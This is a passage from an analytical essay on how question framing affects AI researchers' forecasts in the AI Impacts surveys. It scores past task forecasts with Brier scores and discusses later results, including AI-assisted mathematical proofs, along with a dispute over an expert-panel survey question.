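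Two shorter versions of the question would help test the remaining explanations. Some respondents could see a single fixed-years box, so they would have no list to fill in and nothing to divide. Others could see only the 50% box of the fixed-probabilities question, so they would not give an interval. If a gap of the usual size remained between these two groups, a low starting point would become a much stronger candidate explanation.

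A further group could answer in both framings. *Coherence and Consistency of Investors' Probability Judgments* used a similar design, in which participants with identical information about the same stocks estimated the probability that a stock would reach a threshold and also gave a median and intervals for its value. AI Impacts could put the two framings in random order, show each respondent where their answers conflict, and ask which one they want to change and why. Someone who had misread the boxes could then say so. People may work out their second set of answers from the first, so AI Impacts should use only first answers to measure the gap. The revisions would show which answers researchers stand by after seeing both, though not which are more accurate.

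## Which framing forecast better, and how far to trust the surveys

The 2022 forecasts of 29 and 46 years put HLMI in 2051 and 2068, so nobody can score them yet. Some of the 2016 forecasts for narrow tasks can be tested now, because their dates have passed.

### The first scoring, in 2023

Levermore (2023) judged which of the 32 tasks AI systems had publicly achieved by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. The survey's definition of feasible allows a lab a further year to achieve a task, so Levermore compared these outcomes with the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey. AI systems had achieved ten tasks, compared with the roughly nine implied by the forecasts, which had a Brier score of 0.21.

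A Brier score averages the squared differences between probabilities and outcomes. If an event happens, a forecast of 90% scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 and a forecast of 10% scores 0.81. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25, so 0.21 is modestly better. Someone who knew that AI would achieve ten of the tasks, but not which ones, could have given each task 31% and also scored 0.21.

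Levermore scored only the fixed-probabilities answers, because the first date in the fixed-years question was still more than three years away, so we can't tell from the result which framing forecast better. When Levermore made all the dates 1.5 times later, the score worsened to 0.26 or 0.27 (the post gives both figures). Making them 1.5 times earlier worsened it to 0.29. The later dates only roughly approximate the fixed-years group's answers, because that group's 50% dates were twice as late for some tasks, such as sorting long lists, and no later for others, such as transcribing speech.

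The score also depends heavily on a few judgements about which tasks had been achieved. Levermore used the last probability a forecast had reached by the deadline, so a task with a 10% chance after 5 years and a 50% chance after 10 counted as 10%. Six of the achieved tasks counted as 10%, and they account for about 70% of the total penalty. If Levermore had judged two of them not yet achieved, the score would have improved by 0.05, as much as the difference in score between the original and later forecasts. Levermore calls the judgements somewhat subjective and gives a 90% interval of 7 to 15 achieved tasks.

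### The ten-year answers

The fixed-years group's first forecasts covered the ten years ending in mid-2026. All ten tasks that Levermore counted as achieved fall within that period, so both framings can be scored on them. The table uses the median answers that AI Impacts published. For image classification and poker, the fixed-probabilities group's date for a 90% chance came before the ten years ended, and the table counts both as 90%.

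| Task achieved by February 2023 | Fixed-probabilities | Penalty | Fixed-years | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort images of unfamiliar objects into classes | 90% | 0.01 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 50% | 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Transcribe speech in a noisy place | 50% | 0.25 | 65% | 0.12 |
| Learn to sort very long lists | 90% | 0.01 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Write simple Python code | 50% | 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 |
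| Answer factoid questions | 90% | 0.01 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 50% | 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Answer questions with no definite answer | 50% | 0.25 | 40% | 0.36 |
| Explain a machine's moves in a game | 50% | 0.25 | 30% | 0.49 |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| *Mean* | | *0.15* | | *0.26* |

The fixed-probabilities group did better, but the table contains only tasks that AI has already achieved, so a group that answered 100% to everything would get a perfect score. Fast progress makes the list longer and so favours whichever framing gives earlier dates, even if its probabilities are badly calibrated. If a group is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the tasks it gives a 90% chance should happen.

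The fixed-probabilities group gave nine tasks at least a 90% chance within ten years. Four are in the table. The other five, none of which Levermore counted as achieved in 2023, are:

- handling telephone banking as well as human operators
- beating the best StarCraft 2 players from a video of the screen
- beating the best Angry Birds players on new levels
- outplaying novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of practice
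- folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee.

The group was well calibrated at 90% if about four of these five tasks were feasible by mid-2026. If none were, the five tasks would add 4.05 to the fixed-probabilities group's total penalty and 1.92 to the fixed-years group's, which would put the fixed-years group ahead across all 15 tasks.

A rougher comparison adds up the median probabilities for all 32 tasks, which gives about 13 tasks feasible by mid-2026 in the fixed-years framing and about 18 in the fixed-probabilities framing. The higher number looks closer to the truth. AI had already achieved ten of the tasks by early 2023, and the others included writing a good high-school history essay and translating as well as an untrained bilingual person, both of which language models now do routinely.

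Even a complete scoring would be a weaker test than 32 tasks suggest. Half the tasks in the table involve answering questions, explaining or writing code, and they all became feasible through progress in language models. Levermore found that AI had advanced faster than forecast in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics. If the outcomes of any two tasks have a correlation of ρ, then n tasks carry about as much information as

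n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 32 tasks and a correlation of 0.3, chosen only for illustration, that is about three.

### A mathematics problem expected in 2050

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also asked when AI would solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The pooled forecast was 27 years, or 2050. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026).

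Whether this fulfils the forecast depends on how much human help is allowed. Alpöge guided the approach until near the end, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), so the proof would not count if the forecast strictly requires no further human input. A result from 2 December comes closer to meeting that requirement. An internal Anthropic model found a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, and the company's researchers confirmed it (*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026). On either reading, the forecast was more than 20 years too late.

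The 27 years come from both framings together, so this error does not favour one over the other. The 2016 survey included a related task, proving publishable theorems routinely and autonomously. The fixed-probabilities group gave this a 10% chance of being feasible within ten years, and the fixed-years group gave it 5%. If the task counts as feasible by 2026, which is debatable because the machine must also choose which theorems to prove, the penalties are 0.81 and 0.90 respectively. Both groups would have been badly wrong, and the framing would have made little difference.

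Researchers also disagreed widely when asked the same question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes a 2025 survey about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% and another quarter at about 30%. If the Riemann proof counts, those forecasts have squared errors of 0.04 and 0.49.

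Other recent forecasts were also too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of experts and experienced forecasters about a benchmark of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to reach 14% accuracy in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that AI experts had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress, though by less than the general public had.

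This is a reason to prefer earlier dates, and so to lean towards the fixed-probabilities forecast, but it isn't evidence that this framing measures researchers' beliefs better. If researchers tend to underestimate the pace of progress, both forecasts should be earlier, and the fixed-probabilities forecast needs less correction because its dates are already earlier.

### Equal weights and wide ranges

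Grace and colleagues write in the preprint on the 2023 survey that they still do not know whether one framing is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. This is sensible if the truth lies between the two forecasts, but it cannot remove the error when both are wrong in the same direction, as they probably were about mathematics.

In both the preprint and the journal version, Grace and colleagues also count framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts, because an average answer is a poor guide if seemingly unimportant changes in wording can shift it a lot. They still consider AI researchers among the people best placed to make educated guesses. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace lists inconsistency between framings first among the survey's serious limitations and recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates. AI Impacts discovered the problem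 by asking in several ways, and a survey with only one version of each question would have looked more reliable than it was.

Adamczewski argues for even more pooling. AI Impacts combines the two framings but reports HLMI and full automation of labor separately, which lets readers choose the date they prefer. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found that six gave only the HLMI date, one also gave the later date for full automation, and 13 gave neither. Adamczewski therefore combines all the answers into one forecast, with a 20% chance of automation by 2048 and 80% by 2103, and advises against quoting a single median year.

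Adamczewski also shows that the middle half of respondents gave between a 1% and a 60% chance of automation by 2048. In a footnote, Adamczewski grants that this range partly reflects the wording of the questions, and that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree. Adamczewski replies that science always combines things that differ in some ways, and must do so to produce useful results.

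Showing the range is clearly better than giving a single year. One combined curve is harder to justify because it hides how much of the spread comes from how the questions were framed. Plotting each framing's range separately would show this, and AI Impacts could still publish a pooled figure next to it.

The confidence intervals in the published charts show only how much the average might change if AI Impacts had sampled other researchers, not the effect of framing. A large enough sample would shrink these intervals almost to nothing but leave the 17-year gap between the framings. A reader who wants to allow for framing can use the two forecasts as a rough minimum range: 2051 to 2068 for the 2022 survey, and 2040 to 2057 for 2023.

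### Changes over time

The table compares the framing gap with other differences in the survey's dates, using AI Impacts' recalculated figures.

| Difference | Years |
|---|---|
| HLMI date in the 2016 survey (2061) and the 2022 survey (2060) | 1 |
| HLMI forecasts in 2023 from people who took their first degree in Asia and from others | 11 |
| HLMI date in the 2022 survey (2060) and the 2023 survey (2047) | 13 |
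| HLMI forecasts in the two framings, in both 2022 and 2023 | 17 |
| HLMI (2047) and full automation of labor (2116) in 2023 | 69 |
| HLMI (2060) and full automation of labor (2164) in 2022 | 104 |

The one-year change between 2016 and 2022 is too small to mean much. A rise in the share of fixed-years answers from 50% to 55% would by itself have moved the pooled date by roughly 0.05 × 17 years, or about 10 months.

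The shift in forecasts between 2022 and 2023 is much better evidence. A bias that is the same in both surveys cancels out when we compare them, and the forecast moved 12 years earlier within each framing. Grace and colleagues tested the shift among people in the fixed-probabilities framing and found it very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001). Forecasts for full automation, all four named occupations and 21 of the 32 narrow tasks also moved earlier.

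The longer trend is less clear, and its direction depends on the question. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for full automation moved from 2136 to 2164, while the HLMI date barely changed. Grace and colleagues also compared forecasts for 18 narrow tasks with the 2016 results, and 15 had moved later.

Comparisons between groups can also hold in both framings. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey that used both framings to ask AI researchers and the public about AI systems with subjective experience. Each group also predicted both groups' answers. Researchers expected the public to give a higher probability than other researchers in the fixed-years framing, and an earlier date in the fixed-probabilities framing. Members of the public expected the opposite in both framings. This supports using such surveys to compare groups, even where the dates are unreliable.

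AI Impacts has since run a 2024 edition and reported the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Splitting those answers by framing would show whether the two forecasts moved together again.

### Tasks, occupations and extinction

The difference between tasks and occupations is four times the framing gap in 2023 and six times in 2022. Framing might not explain all of it, because only the HLMI question includes the condition about scientific activity and only the occupation questions come after questions about particular jobs. Grace and colleagues also suspect that some people picture physical work when they read about occupations, or forecast when employers will adopt the machines instead of when the machines could do the work.

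None of these differences obviously justifies a 69-year gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives HLMI an older definition, in which machines need only match a typical human in most professions, and this makes the gap look more reasonable than it is. Under the definition that respondents read, full automation requires little beyond HLMI.

Wording can have far larger effects on very small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, who asked college graduates about the risk of human extinction from AI. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), the median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times smaller, when they filled in a "1 in X" chance after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning.

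Grace doubts that this undermines AI researchers' answers about extinction. In the *FAQ*, Grace points out that someone who thought the risk was tiny and wanted to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Researchers who have thought more about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers, and Grace knows of no other study that has found such a large effect. The "1 in X" answers may also be less accurate, since the examples could have pulled them down. For timelines, the result is most relevant to answers near zero, such as the 2016 median of a 0.01% chance of full automation within 20 years.

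### The 2025 dispute over an expert panel

*A major flaw* criticizes a question that the Forecasting Research Institute put to its panel in 2025. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, with no slower option. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. The post argues that this could anchor panellists to fast progress, and that nobody can measure the effect without testing another version of the question.

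One of the report's authors, replying in a personal capacity, said that panellists had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and thought panellists could understand this. The author added that the question was one of many in a varied set and that the institute was testing for framing effects within the panel, but agreed that the report should make the "best match" wording clear.

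Progress since then has weakened the complaint that the slow scenario was too ambitious, at least for software. METR, which measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can do, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models succeed half the time on some tasks of up to 27 hours. The point about testing a second version still holds, because a question can distort answers even if its scenarios turn out to be realistic.

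The post also pointed out an error in how the institute reported the results. The question asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030, but the institute presented the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability of that scenario. A panellist's answer can be very different from the probability they assign. Suppose a panellist sees a 23% chance of rapid progress and expects everyone to agree in 2030 on what happened. The average share choosing "rapid" would be 23%, but the most likely share would be zero, and the question did not specify which to give. In December 2025 the institute changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.
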